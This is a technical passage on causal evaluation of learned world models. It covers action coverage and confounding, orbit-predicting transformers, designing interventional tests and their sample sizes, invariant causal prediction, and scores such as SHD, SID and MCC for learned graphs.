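The second theorem covers imperfect training. Let Δ_enc be the amount by which the encoder's loss exceeds the minimum when it has the best possible predictor, and let Δ_pred be the average squared difference between the learned predictor and that best one. If Δ_enc is small compared with γ, the encoder's error is at most a constant times Δ_enc/γ. The error of the transition function is at most a constant times

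Δ_pred + (1 + ‖A‖²) Δ_enc/γ,

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. This bound applies only to actions chosen by the behaviour policy.

The third theorem shows how much a predictor's error can grow when the actions change. For any δ above zero, there is a predictor whose excess on-policy error is δ, but whose error is δ/ρ when the actions keep the same average in each state and have a variance of 1 in every direction. Zhang and colleagues call the second error counterfactual, although in Pearl's terms it concerns interventions. They build the predictor by adding a mistake to the true one. The mistake is proportional to how far the action departs from what the policy usually does, measured in the direction where the policy varies least. For a policy with exploration noise of standard deviation σ, ρ equals σ², so the error grows by a factor of 1/σ². The model in which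 advertising has no effect is an example, with δ = 0.0016 and σ = 0.1.

When σ = 0 and the policy is a = Kz, the data determine only the combined matrix A + BK, which corresponds to the 0.82 in the shop example.

The third theorem shows that a bad predictor exists, but not that training will find it. To test what training finds, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 steps from systems with two-dimensional states and actions, observed through four different nonlinear distortions. They varied σ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall spread of the actions the same, so histograms of the actions would look alike across datasets. At σ = 0, the networks predicted the outcomes of recorded actions accurately but made large errors on other actions. These errors shrank as σ rose.

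The errors also affected planning. A planner compared 210 action sequences of six steps each and chose the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to the goal. When the recorded actions varied little, the chosen sequence could end far from where the model had predicted. With enough variation, the planning error almost disappeared.

In a separate experiment that varied the representation margin, errors changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero. A positive margin is therefore sufficient for recovering the state but doesn't seem to be necessary.

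The theorems require linear Gaussian dynamics and observations that reveal the whole state, so they don't apply to most robots with a single camera. They also assume the noise is independent of the action, which excludes confounding. They guarantee the average effect of each action. Because the state is recovered only up to a rotation, they don't establish which state variables cause which others.

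### What a planner does with the errors

The dependence on coverage also holds for nonlinear dynamics. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) considers a predictor that sees the full history of actions and observations and learns by minimising log loss. A predictor with the lowest possible loss must be right about every history and action that occurs in training, but its predictions elsewhere can be anything. If a predictor's training loss exceeds the minimum by η, its excess loss under a new policy is at most κη, where κ is the largest ratio of how often the new policy reaches a given history and action to how often the training policy did.

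This ratio can grow quickly over several steps. If a plan has five actions and the old policy took each of them one time in ten, κ is 100,000. If the old policy never took one of them, κ is infinite. Planning adds to the problem because a planner searches for the best predicted result, so it tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates.

A few poorly covered actions do not necessarily make a plan unreliable. For returns between 0 and 1, Suwandi shows that the error in a policy's predicted value is at most the probability of reaching a situation where the ratio exceeds some limit c, plus √((ln 2)cη/2). With c = 100 and η = 0.0001 bits, the second term is about 0.06.

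*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the transition function can reverse the ranking of two actions. If one action reaches the goal 50.1% of the time and another 49.9%, a model with the two figures swapped is off by only 0.2 percentage points but ranks the worse action first. Taking that action lowers the chance of reaching the goal by the same 0.2 points. The shop's problem is more serious because a model with a small on-policy error can still be very wrong about the actions a planner is comparing. *Dual-Frontier* also gives the opposite example, in which a model gets a transition completely wrong but ranks every action correctly because no reward depends on that transition.

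### Low error in current world models

The same problem appears in current world models. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's recent motion can reveal its next action, and that much of the next state is the same whichever action it takes. A model can therefore predict well from the motion and still get the effects of actions wrong.

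To measure this, Min and colleagues returned a simulator to exactly the same state and ran different action sequences from it. They split the mean squared error of a model's predictions into two parts:

- The shared error is the squared distance between the average predicted outcome and the average real outcome.
- The action-response error is the error that remains after subtracting those averages, so it measures mistakes about how the outcomes differ between actions.

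The shared error and the action-response error add up exactly to the total error. For the shop at z = 0, with budgets of −1 and 1, the model in which advertising does nothing has a shared error of 0 and an action-response error of 0.16.

Min and colleagues tested four kinds of model (PLDM, PreJEPA, DINO-WM and DreamerV3) on four simulated tasks, with 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting states per task. The shared error was larger than the error in the action responses in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. In six combinations, correcting the action responses gave a better ranking of the sequences and a better top 30 than correcting the shared error, even though it left more total error.

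The other ten combinations were inconclusive on at least one of these comparisons. In a separate study of another model, LeWM, correcting the shared error worked better than correcting the action responses on two tasks. So the total error is a poor guide to which part to fix, but the action responses aren't always the most important part.

When Min and colleagues masked or shuffled the actions, every model's predictions got worse, so none of the models was ignoring them. But a model can use its actions and still predict their effects incorrectly. On PushT, a task where a block must be pushed into place, DreamerV3's predicted effects after five model steps were almost exactly the right size on average, but their direction had a cosine of only 0.33 with the true direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

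Low prediction error can also come from a poor representation. When Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWM's training that prevents collapse, its prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but its planning success fell on every task. With a representation that had not collapsed, they checked whether the distance to the encoded goal ranked action sequences correctly. On Reacher, a two-jointed arm, the rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.46 for predicted outcomes and 0.98 for encodings of the real outcomes, so the predictor had lost relevant information that the representation kept. On the Cube task, the correlation was close to zero even for the real outcomes, so better predictions alone would not have fixed the ranking.

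Min and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by changing the training objective. Some changes improved the predicted action responses, but none clearly improved planning success over ordinary training for the same length of time.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits accurately had learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets and their star, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins, and learned to predict the next position. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

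In Newtonian mechanics, the next position depends on a state made up of masses, relative positions and velocities. To find out whether the transformer relied on this state, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalises from a small amount of new data. With a finite number of states, it works as follows:

1. Assign each state the label 0 or 1 at random.
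2. Fine-tune the model on 100 examples with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A model that relies on the state should give the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, and often different predictions for inputs in different states. Vafa and colleagues score these properties separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model.

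They ran this version of the probe on the board game Othello, among other systems. A transformer trained on Othello games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. The trained network was also worse at telling boards apart when they allowed the same moves, which suggests that it mainly kept the information needed to choose legal moves.

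But the network did learn something about the board from training on games. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more tiles, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained network. A model can therefore score low on the probe and still have learned something useful about the state.

For orbits, the state is continuous, and the labels were linear functions of it. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

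They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. Its force vectors for our own solar system were poor, even though it had been given 1% of the true forces. To test force magnitudes, they used 10,000 simulated systems and searched for a short formula that matched the transformer's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m_1m_2/r². Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, one of which, cos(cos(2.19m_1)), doesn't include the distance. The same search applied to an oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

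Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning caused the failure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear function from its internal activations to the force. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar parameters, the function's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's information about speed and distance, which they attribute to every star in the fine-tuning data having the same mass.

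That explanation fits the solar system test, which has only one star. It fits the test of force magnitudes less well, because Vafa and colleagues report drawing the star masses from a wide range. The linear readout also does not show whether the network uses the force when it predicts positions. Still, Internò and colleagues give a good reason not to treat a fine-tuned network as direct evidence of what the original network contained. In a supernova simulation, fine-tuning produced fairly accurate energy estimates from a network whose original activations contained almost no readable information about energy.

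Finding a compact law is also different from getting the causes right. A vast table with the correct next position for every position and velocity would show what happens if somebody pushes a planet, although it contains no formula. Kepler's ellipses are compact, but they only describe undisturbed orbits. Vafa and colleagues didn't move a planet or change a star's mass partway through an orbit, so the strange formulas they found are better evidence about what the transformer carried over to a new task than about whether it would predict the effects of a push.

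### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the transformer's failure to three design choices. One is the use of bins, each of which starts with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of the coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without reliable positions, the network can hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

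Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes this problem, but when the network uses its own predictions as inputs, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers then gave better predictions than bins at every amount of training data they tried.

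The remaining choice is how many past positions the network can use. Liu and colleagues searched its activations for linear readouts of the force and of the shape of the orbit:

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two past positions, the network represents the force that Newton's law requires. Given 100, it seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. The networks given more past positions also predicted better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore mean choosing the less Newtonian one.

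The high score for force is less surprising than it looks. For short time steps of length Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + Δt² F(t),

where F is the force per unit of mass. The first two terms are a simple linear combination of the inputs, so a network that has only two positions and predicts accurately must calculate something close to the force. The simulated sun also had the same mass in every orbit, so nothing in the data could teach the network how force depends on that mass.

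The two models would make different predictions after a push. In the units that Liu and colleagues use, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves at a speed of 1. Suppose something speeds it up to 1.2 without changing its direction. Under Newton's law, it would then move out to a distance of 2.57 before coming back, whereas on the old orbit it would stay at a distance of 1. A network limited to two positions has the information it needs to predict the new path once both positions come from after the push. At that point, a network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions is still using mostly positions from the old orbit.

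No orbit in the training data contains such a push, so training doesn't determine what the second network would predict. The history of positions plays the same role here as the budget in the shop example. Limiting the network to two positions solves the problem, but that limit is an assumption about physics that the researchers supplied. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in situations outside its training data, but they didn't test this with interventions.

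A later study also found that the best design for forecasting can differ from the best design for learning about forces. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, gave orbit models of nine designs 25 force labels per orbit and compared the predicted force directions with the true ones. The average cosine between them was 0.34 for an ordinary next-position model. The highest average, 0.54, came from a model that used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective about how each body's representation changes over time. A different design, which calculated interactions between pairs of bodies, made the most accurate standard forecasts. The force comparison used one training run per design, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

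### Four sources of the gap

Several faults can make an accurate model wrong about causes, and they need different remedies.

When **the recorded actions vary too little**, several models tie, or almost tie, for the lowest error. Randomly changing the actions breaks an exact tie, but collecting more data from the same policy doesn't. An engineer can check for this problem before training a world model by trying to predict the recorded actions from the state and the recent history. If the predictions are almost perfect, the data contain little information about the actions' effects.

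**Confounding** can produce a single best predictor that is wrong, as it did with the heater and the cold fronts. It can also hide a lack of action variation. Suppose the shop's manager also reads a forecast w of weak demand, which isn't in the records, and advertises more when demand looks weak:

a(t) := 0.8z(t) + w(t)
z(t+1) := 0.5z(t) + 0.4a(t) − 0.6w(t) + e

If w has a variance of 1, the budget now varies widely for any given level of sales. But the forecast can be calculated from the budget and sales, since w = a − 0.8z, and the best prediction of next week's sales is 0.98z − 0.2a. Advertising therefore seems to reduce sales, and more records only make this wrong estimate more precise. Adding the forecast to the records removes the confounding but brings back the shop's original problem, because z and w together determine the budget exactly. Setting the budget at random would solve both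 problems.

A model can have the wrong variables even when the actions are random. If its encoder discards a block's position, the model can't correctly predict what happens when the block is moved. Even a model that correctly predicts the effect of every action may store mixtures of the real variables, as in the rotated model of the two lamps.

**Shortcuts** are rules that work only while conditions match those in training. The orbit data had no actions to randomise, and the researchers chose the starting conditions at random, so there was no confounder. Two exact positions were enough to calculate the next one, yet the network given 100 positions appears to have relied on the shape of the past orbit. Training on more undisturbed orbits would not discourage this, because continuing the ellipse predicts them well. The training data would need to include orbits disturbed partway through, for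 example by a push or a change in the star's mass.

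## Designing an interventional test of a learned graph

The shop's records could not refute a wrong model of advertising, but a few weeks with randomly chosen budgets could. A test of a learned graph follows the same idea in four steps:

1. Write down what the graph predicts for interventions that are absent from the training data.
2. Find a rival graph that fits the existing data about as well, and an intervention on which the two disagree.
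3. Carry out that intervention in the environment, on randomly chosen runs.
4. Compare the outcome with both predictions, including the variables that should not have changed.

The heater chain has a rival in which the heater affects both the meter and the room temperature, and the meter also affects the room temperature. No experiment on the heater alone can distinguish the two graphs, but setting the meter to 3 can, because the chain then predicts an average room temperature of 0 and the rival predicts 1.5. The room temperature has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so if the chain is right, about 20 runs with the meter set to 3 will probably be enough to reject the rival.

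The last step needs care because a model can react to an intervention without reacting to the right things. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a strategy game in which civilisations trade and fight. It compares the models' forecasts before and after edits to saved games, some of them real, such as changing a civilisation's treasury, and others placebos that should have had almost no effect. The models changed their forecasts as much after a placebo as after a real edit. On a scale where predicting no effect scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3, although most predicted the direction of change better than chance. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) applies the same standard to video models by requiring that whatever two real outcomes have in common also stay the same in the two generated videos.

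### What to set, and how

Suppose a robot pushes a block across a table. A tester can intervene on the action by choosing the push at random, which tests the arrows out of the action. Moving the block by hand intervenes on a state variable, the block's position, and tests the arrows out of it. Oiling the table intervenes on a mechanism and tests whether the model's equations are separate, because the equation for the sliding block should change and the one for the robot's arm should not. Kim recommends testing world models with action substitutions and object interventions held out of training, and with causal effects that appear only after a delay.

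Interventions can also be hard or soft. A powerful air conditioner that holds the room at one temperature is a hard intervention, because it cuts the arrow from the heater to the room temperature. An open window that makes the room 3 degrees colder at every heater setting is a soft one, because the heater still affects the temperature. Both change the meter reading without affecting the heater, so either can refute the reversed chain. But the heater and the meter become independent only under the hard intervention. A tester who mistakes the open window for a hard intervention would find the heater and the meter still correlated and might wrongly reject the true graph.

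A test of mechanisms should change only the mechanism. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) trained a world model on pairs of simulator runs that differed only in one action, then tested it on blocks with a new mass and friction. Its error in predicting the effects of actions was about 20% lower than that of a model trained on the same runs without comparing the pairs. But the test runs also removed a correlation, present in training, between a visual pattern and the outcome. In a separate test that only reversed this correlation, the error was 3.9% lower. The new physics therefore probably accounts for much of the larger difference, but the size of its contribution can't be determined from this design.

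### Total and direct effects

An arrow in a causal graph represents a direct effect, which is the effect that remains when all the other variables are held fixed. Setting one variable and observing what changes doesn't test for an arrow, because it measures the total effect through every path. For example, setting the heater to 1 raises the average meter reading by 2, but the true graph has no arrow from the heater to the meter because the direct effect is zero.

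A total effect can also be zero when the direct effects are nonzero, as in the house with the outdoor sensor. Even if somebody could set the weather there, the average room temperature would change only if the heater's output were held fixed.

When all arrows run from one time step to the next, a tester can isolate a direct effect by resetting the full state and changing one variable. Recall the system in which x drives y, y drives z, and each variable keeps half its value from one step to the next. Start two runs from the same state with the same noise, but raise x by 1 in the second. The differences between the runs are:

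| Time | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the reset | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One step later | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two steps later | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

After one step, z has not changed, so there is no arrow from x to z. The change in z after two steps is a total effect of x that passed through y.

An interventional test of a learned graph requires resetting everything that could affect the outcome. Resani and Shi save the simulator's complete state, including its contact records and random numbers, so that a replay is exact. In one experiment, four simulated objects formed a ring in which each affected the next, and three irrelevant variables were correlated with the action during training. A model trained to identify the object that responded immediately was correct in 99.95% of test cases. A model required only to let the action enter at a single variable chose an irrelevant one every time. Training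 on the order in which the other objects began to respond recovered all four arrows of the ring. That order is weaker evidence than a separate reset for each object, because an object that responded one step earlier is only a candidate cause.

As in passive recordings, an indirect effect can look direct if the observations skip time steps. Resani and Shi varied how many stages of an effect fell within one observed step. As the number rose from one to four, the F1 score for direct arrows, which penalises both missed and false ones, fell from 0.999 to 0.337, while the prediction error hardly changed. The learned arrows still showed fairly well which objects an effect could reach within the interval, with scores of 0.89 or more.

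Video models are harder to reset to the same state. *What-If World* (2026) generates two videos from the same real frame and scene description, changing one physical variable in the prompt. A frame and a description don't determine every speed or mass, so the videos may differ partly because the model filled in these details differently.

### When an intervention misses its target

Suppose an intervention that raises x by 1 also raises y by 0.4. One step later, the change in y has raised z by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the tester wrongly draws an arrow from x to z. More runs would only make the tester more confident in this mistake. Measuring every variable immediately after the intervention would reveal the change in y.

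A second tool with different side effects can then correct for it. Say it raises x by 1 but lowers y by 0.2, and z falls by 0.1. If the effects are linear, with sizes b_x and b_y,

b_x + 0.4b_y = 0.2
b_x − 0.2b_y = −0.1,

which gives b_y = 0.5 and b_x = 0. If every available tool moved x and y in the same proportion, the two effects could not be separated.

Side effects on unrecorded variables are harder to catch. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated row of dominoes, with one variable per domino for whether it falls. To make a domino fall, they tilt it and let go. They check that it fell, but warn that this doesn't show that the action left the other variables' mechanisms unchanged. For example, the way a domino falls might affect its neighbour, but the variable records only whether it fell.

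An intervention may also fail. If a robot's command to move a block works only half the time, the average effect of the command is half the effect of the move. Discarding the failed runs can bias the comparison, because failures may be more common with heavy blocks, which would leave a smaller share of heavy blocks in the remaining runs than in the control runs.

Some interventions are impossible. Nobody can change the position of a robot's hand without changing a joint angle or the arm itself, or put one solid block inside another. If testing an arrow would require such an intervention, the arrow remains untested, and the claim about the graph should not include it unless there is other evidence for it.

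Exact resets are also impossible outside a simulator. Resani and Shi point out that real trials differ in their noise and exact starting state, so differences between their results are noisy and may be biased. Random assignment removes the bias on average, but not the noise. Software can also be noisy. In the strategy game, reloading or editing a saved game can change how the program uses its random numbers, so Li and colleagues also rerun each game without an edit.

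### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a tester compares runs in which somebody set a variable with control runs, using n runs in each arm. If an effect shifts the average outcome by d standard deviations, the number needed for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect) at the 5% significance level is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For d = 0.2, this gives 392 runs per arm. An effect half as large needs four times as many runs, and so does a command that works only half the time, because it halves the average effect.

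Exact replays can eliminate most of these runs. If the two arms share a starting state and most of their noise, so that their outcomes have a correlation of 0.9, about 39 pairs are enough. A stronger intervention also reduces the number of runs. With linear effects, moving the variable twice as far cuts it from 392 to 98, though a large enough move may take the system outside the range where its equations hold.

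Testing a whole graph takes more runs than testing one arrow. Ten variables have 10 × 9 = 90 possible arrows. If none of them is real, testing each at the 5% level will still produce about 4.5 false arrows on average. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 90, which keeps the chance of even one false arrow to at most 5%. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.45, and each arm then needs about 920 runs. An arm that sets one variable tests its arrows to the other nine at once, so ten such arms and a shared control arm need about 10,000 runs in all.

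The graph may still be incomplete. If 20 arrows are real and each has an effect of 0.2, tests with 80% power will miss four of them on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of finding all 20 would be about 1%. Raising that chance to about 82% would take 99% power for each arrow, which requires about 1,670 runs per arm.

Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that the arrow is absent. With 392 runs per arm and an observed difference of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.14 standard deviations, which rules out an effect of 0.2 but not one of 0.1. An effect may also appear only in untested states, such as when a door is unlocked, or it may change the spread of an outcome and not its average. Reporting the largest effect consistent with the data, along with the states tested, is more useful than reporting that the arrow is absent.

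### Using changes that nobody controlled

Sometimes a tester can't set the variables but has data from several environments, such as different factories or different versions of a robot. Invariant causal prediction uses the differences between environments to look for the direct causes of one target variable. The equation for the target should stay the same when conditions change elsewhere. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) test every possible set of inputs, keep the sets whose relationship to the target is the same in all environments, and return the inputs that all of these sets share.

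Let the target be the room's temperature in the heater chain. In a second environment, the heater settings have four times their usual variance.

| Inputs | First environment | Second environment | Same relationship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | T has variance 5 | T has variance 17 | No |
| M | Predict T as 0.83M | Predict T as 0.94M | No |
| H | Predict T as 2H | Predict T as 2H | Yes |
| H and M | Predict T as H + 0.5M | Predict T as H + 0.5M | Yes |

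The heater is the only input that both surviving sets share, so the method returns the heater, which is correct. The rival's equation, in the last row, survives because only the heater changed. Suppose a third environment has a less accurate meter, with a noise variance of 4. The best prediction of the temperature from H and M becomes 1.6H + 0.2M. If the rival were right, its equation for the temperature would still hold when only the meter changed, so these data refute it, although nobody touched the needle.

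If each test has a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that the result contains no false causes. The method from Peters and colleagues doesn't require knowing which variables changed, and the changes can be hard or soft. But the target's equation must stay the same, and their main results assume that no hidden variable confounds it. For a world model, the target would be one variable's next value. A change in friction could then help find the causes of some variables, but not of the sliding block's position.

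The method protects against false arrows by keeping only inputs that belong to every surviving set, so it often returns nothing. If only the meter differed between the environments, the temperature would have the same distribution in both. The empty set of inputs would then survive, and the method would return no inputs. With too little data, wrong sets survive because the tests can't reject them. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that in practice the result is often empty or includes only a few of the causes.

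Theorems from June 2026 by Kostin and colleagues concern a related problem, in which a learner has plenty of data from one environment, a few labelled examples from a new one and several candidate sets of inputs. To benefit reliably from the best set, the learner needs a number of new examples roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in prediction error between the best set and the others. With far fewer, no algorithm can reliably do as well as the best set, even with two candidates and unlimited data from the old environment. In the linear causal models they study, large changes between environments produce large gaps. The limit applies to prediction, not to finding causes, but it suggests that for both, environments that differ a lot are more useful than many similar ones.

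The requirement that the target's equation never changes can also be relaxed. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) predicts a category whose mechanism varies between environments by using an effect of that category with a stable mechanism. Suppose the effect averages 10 for one category and 4 for the other. If it averages 7 in a new environment, half the cases there must belong to each category. On data from a laboratory light tunnel, the method did better than the alternatives the paper tried. But it only predicts the category and doesn't test each arrow into that variable.

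### Rejecting a graph with passive data

Passive data can sometimes show that a graph is wrong, because a tester can count how many of the independences the graph implies fail in the data. But it is hard to decide how many failures are too many. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) found that half of the independences implied by the accepted graph failed in a dataset about cars.

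Eulig and colleagues compare the graph with copies whose variable names have been shuffled. If more than 5% of the shuffled graphs have as few failures as the original, the test rejects the original as no better than random. The test is easy to pass, as they acknowledge, but many graphs fail it. On data about proteins in human immune cells, it rejected the graph that NOTEARS had learned.

Eulig and colleagues call a graph that passes "corroborated (but not verified)". The test can't distinguish graphs in the same equivalence class, so it can't reject the reversed heater chain without also rejecting the true one. In fact, it can't reject either. There are only six ways to assign three names to a chain, and two of them imply the same independences, so at least a third of the shuffled graphs will always do as well as the original. Eulig and colleagues check for this problem before they run the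 test. They also warn that independences an algorithm used to build a graph can't count as evidence for it.

Another approach, from *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023), is to test the algorithm that produced the graph by running it again on subsets of the variables and looking for contradictions. In the paper's example, the output is that X causes Y when the algorithm runs on X, Y and a third variable, but that Y causes X when the third variable is a different one. At least one of these results must be wrong, so either the data don't meet the algorithm's assumptions or there isn't enough data. The graph over all the variables could still be correct, but the algorithm's output would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

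Consistency is weaker evidence. An algorithm that sorted the variables by some fixed rule, drew every arrow in that order and added a possible confounder to every pair would never produce contradictory results, because its graphs would never determine the size of any effect. Still, across 100 simulated datasets, more contradictions tended to go with more errors in the graph, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the number of arrows in the true graph. Faller and colleagues give no threshold at which an algorithm becomes trustworthy.

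### Choosing interventions from images

In October 2026, Ding and colleagues published a system that chooses its own interventions to learn a graph from images. It starts with the variables but not the connections between them. Its main test scene has seven variables: a pusher, four dominoes, a bell and a lamp.

1. An encoder learns from labelled images to estimate every variable, and then stays fixed.
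2. The system sets each variable in turn and compares the encoder's estimate with the value that the variable actually reached. From these comparisons it learns a correction for each variable, which stretches or shifts the scale but never reverses the order of values.
3. Independence tests on passive images determine which variables are linked, and the direction of some links.
4. The system repeatedly sets the variable with the most undirected links and checks which linked variables respond.
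5. It fits an equation for each variable and predicts what new interventions would do.

The correction in the second step matters because a graph with every arrow correct can still give wrong answers if "3" in the encoder's output doesn't mean the same thing as "3" in the environment.

In a three-run comparison on the domino scene, the system found the true graph with 1,800 or 3,600 intervention records. With the same number of extra passive records instead, six links still had no direction, as the theory of equivalence classes predicts. Choosing the most informative variable to set needed no fewer records than setting the variables in a fixed rotation.

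Correcting the encoder reduced the average error in predicted effects, but only in two of the three runs. A flexible correction did not consistently outperform a linear one. Ding and colleagues also retrained the part of the model that estimates the variables, together with the image decoder. This made the estimates more accurate, but it about doubled the error in predicted effects under ordinary settings and tripled it under larger ones. More accurate estimates of the variables therefore did not reliably lead to more accurate predictions of interventions.

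The complete system was less reliable across eight tasks, recovering the whole graph in two and making four to nine errors in each of the others. It still predicted average outcomes much better than a version without a graph. In the seven-variable domino task, moving to larger settings raised the error by about a fifth with the graph and about sevenfold without it. These figures exclude cases where the system could not produce a usable graph or prediction, so Ding and colleagues caution against reading them as overall success rates.

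The method assumes known variables, no loops, no hidden common causes, faithfulness, and interventions that set only their target. It predicts where a scene settles, not how it moves from one frame to the next. The responses in the fourth step are total effects, so they can show a link's direction but not whether the link is direct. For that, the method relies on the passive tests in the third step. If two effects cancelled in those tests, as in the house with the outdoor sensor, the system would miss the link and would not use its later interventions to look for it.

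## Scoring a learned graph on systems whose causes are known

In most environments, researchers have to check a learned graph one intervention at a time. In a simulator or a purpose-built laboratory device, they know the true causes, so they can score the whole learned graph against the true one. Papers use several such scores, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Counting wrong arrows

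The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows someone would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. Some researchers count a reversal as two changes. If the true graph is the heater chain H → T → M and a learner returns H ← T → M, the distance is 1 because only the first arrow is reversed.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting the wrong conclusions that a hypothetical analyst could draw from a learned graph, instead of the graph's wrong arrows. The analyst trusts the graph and has unlimited passive recordings. For each ordered pair of variables X and Y, the analyst concludes that setting X doesn't change Y if the graph has an arrow from Y to X. Otherwise, the analyst estimates the effect from the recordings, adjusting for X's parents in the graph. The SID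 is the number of pairs for which this method can give a wrong answer.

Three variables make six ordered pairs. An analyst who trusts H ← T → M gets the causal effect wrong for three of them, concluding that the heater affects neither the temperature nor the meter, and that the temperature affects the heater. The SID is therefore 3.

Many learners return an equivalence class instead of a single graph, so *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) reports lower and upper bounds on the SID. A learner that finds the correct class for the heater chain gets bounds of 0 and 6, because the class contains both the true chain and its reversal, which is wrong on all six pairs.

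### Measuring wrong predictions

Interventional prediction error compares a fitted model's predictions under an intervention with the actual outcomes. Suppose we fit linear equations to unlimited recordings of the heater system, set each variable to 1 in turn, and compare the predicted averages of the other two variables with the true ones. The last column gives the mean squared error over the six predictions.

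| Learned graph | SHD | SID | Interventional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chain with an extra arrow H → M | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H → T ← M | 1 | 3 | 1.04 |
| H ← T → M | 1 | 3 | 1.36 |
| H ← T ← M | 2 | 6 | 1.66 |

The first three graphs have the same Hamming distance. The extra arrow is harmless because its fitted coefficient is zero, but reversing either arrow causes large errors. The two graphs with one reversal also have the same SID, but H ← T → M has the larger interventional error, even though it fits the passive recordings perfectly and H → T ← M does not.

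The ranking depends on which interventions we include. If we set only the heater, the errors are 4 for H ← T → M and 2.5 for H → T ← M. If we set only the meter, the errors are 0 and 0.125, which reverses the ranking. Anyone who reports an interventional error should therefore say which interventions it averages over, and ideally choose the ones a planner would use.

Interventional error also depends on the strength of the effects. With a very weak heater, T := 0.1H + U_T, the graph H ← T → M still has an SHD of 1 and an SID of 3, but its interventional error falls from 1.36 to 0.005. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019) gives this as a reason to prefer interventional scores, which penalise a reversed arrow according to how much error it causes.

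Comparing averages can miss errors in the rest of the distribution. Total variation distance accounts for these errors. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. When somebody sets the heater to 1, the temperature ends up between 0.7 and 4.3 with probability 0.89, but the fitted model with graph H ← T → M gives this a probability of 0.35. No other event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.54. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) found that structural scores and total variation distance could rank algorithms differently on commonly used synthetic data.

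A model with the right arrows but a badly estimated coefficient can have a larger interventional error than a model with a wrong but weak arrow. Interventional error measures how good the predictions are, so a claim about the arrows themselves also needs a structural score.

### Scoring learned variables

When a model learns its variables from images, a researcher first has to check whether they match the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the highest average absolute correlation that can be obtained by pairing each true variable with a different learned one. A score of 1 is supposed to mean that the model has found the true variables, apart from their names and scales.

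Suppose an encoder recovers the heater setting exactly but mixes the other two variables. Let t and m be the temperature and the meter reading, each rescaled to variance 1. The encoder returns

a = t + 0.8m
b = 0.8t + m.

Because t and m have a correlation of 0.91, a has a correlation of 0.98 with t, and b has the same correlation with m. The MCC is (1 + 0.98 + 0.98)/3, or about 0.99. Yet a is a poor stand-in for the temperature, because raising a by 1 while holding b fixed means raising the temperature by 2.8 standard deviations and lowering the meter reading by 2.2.

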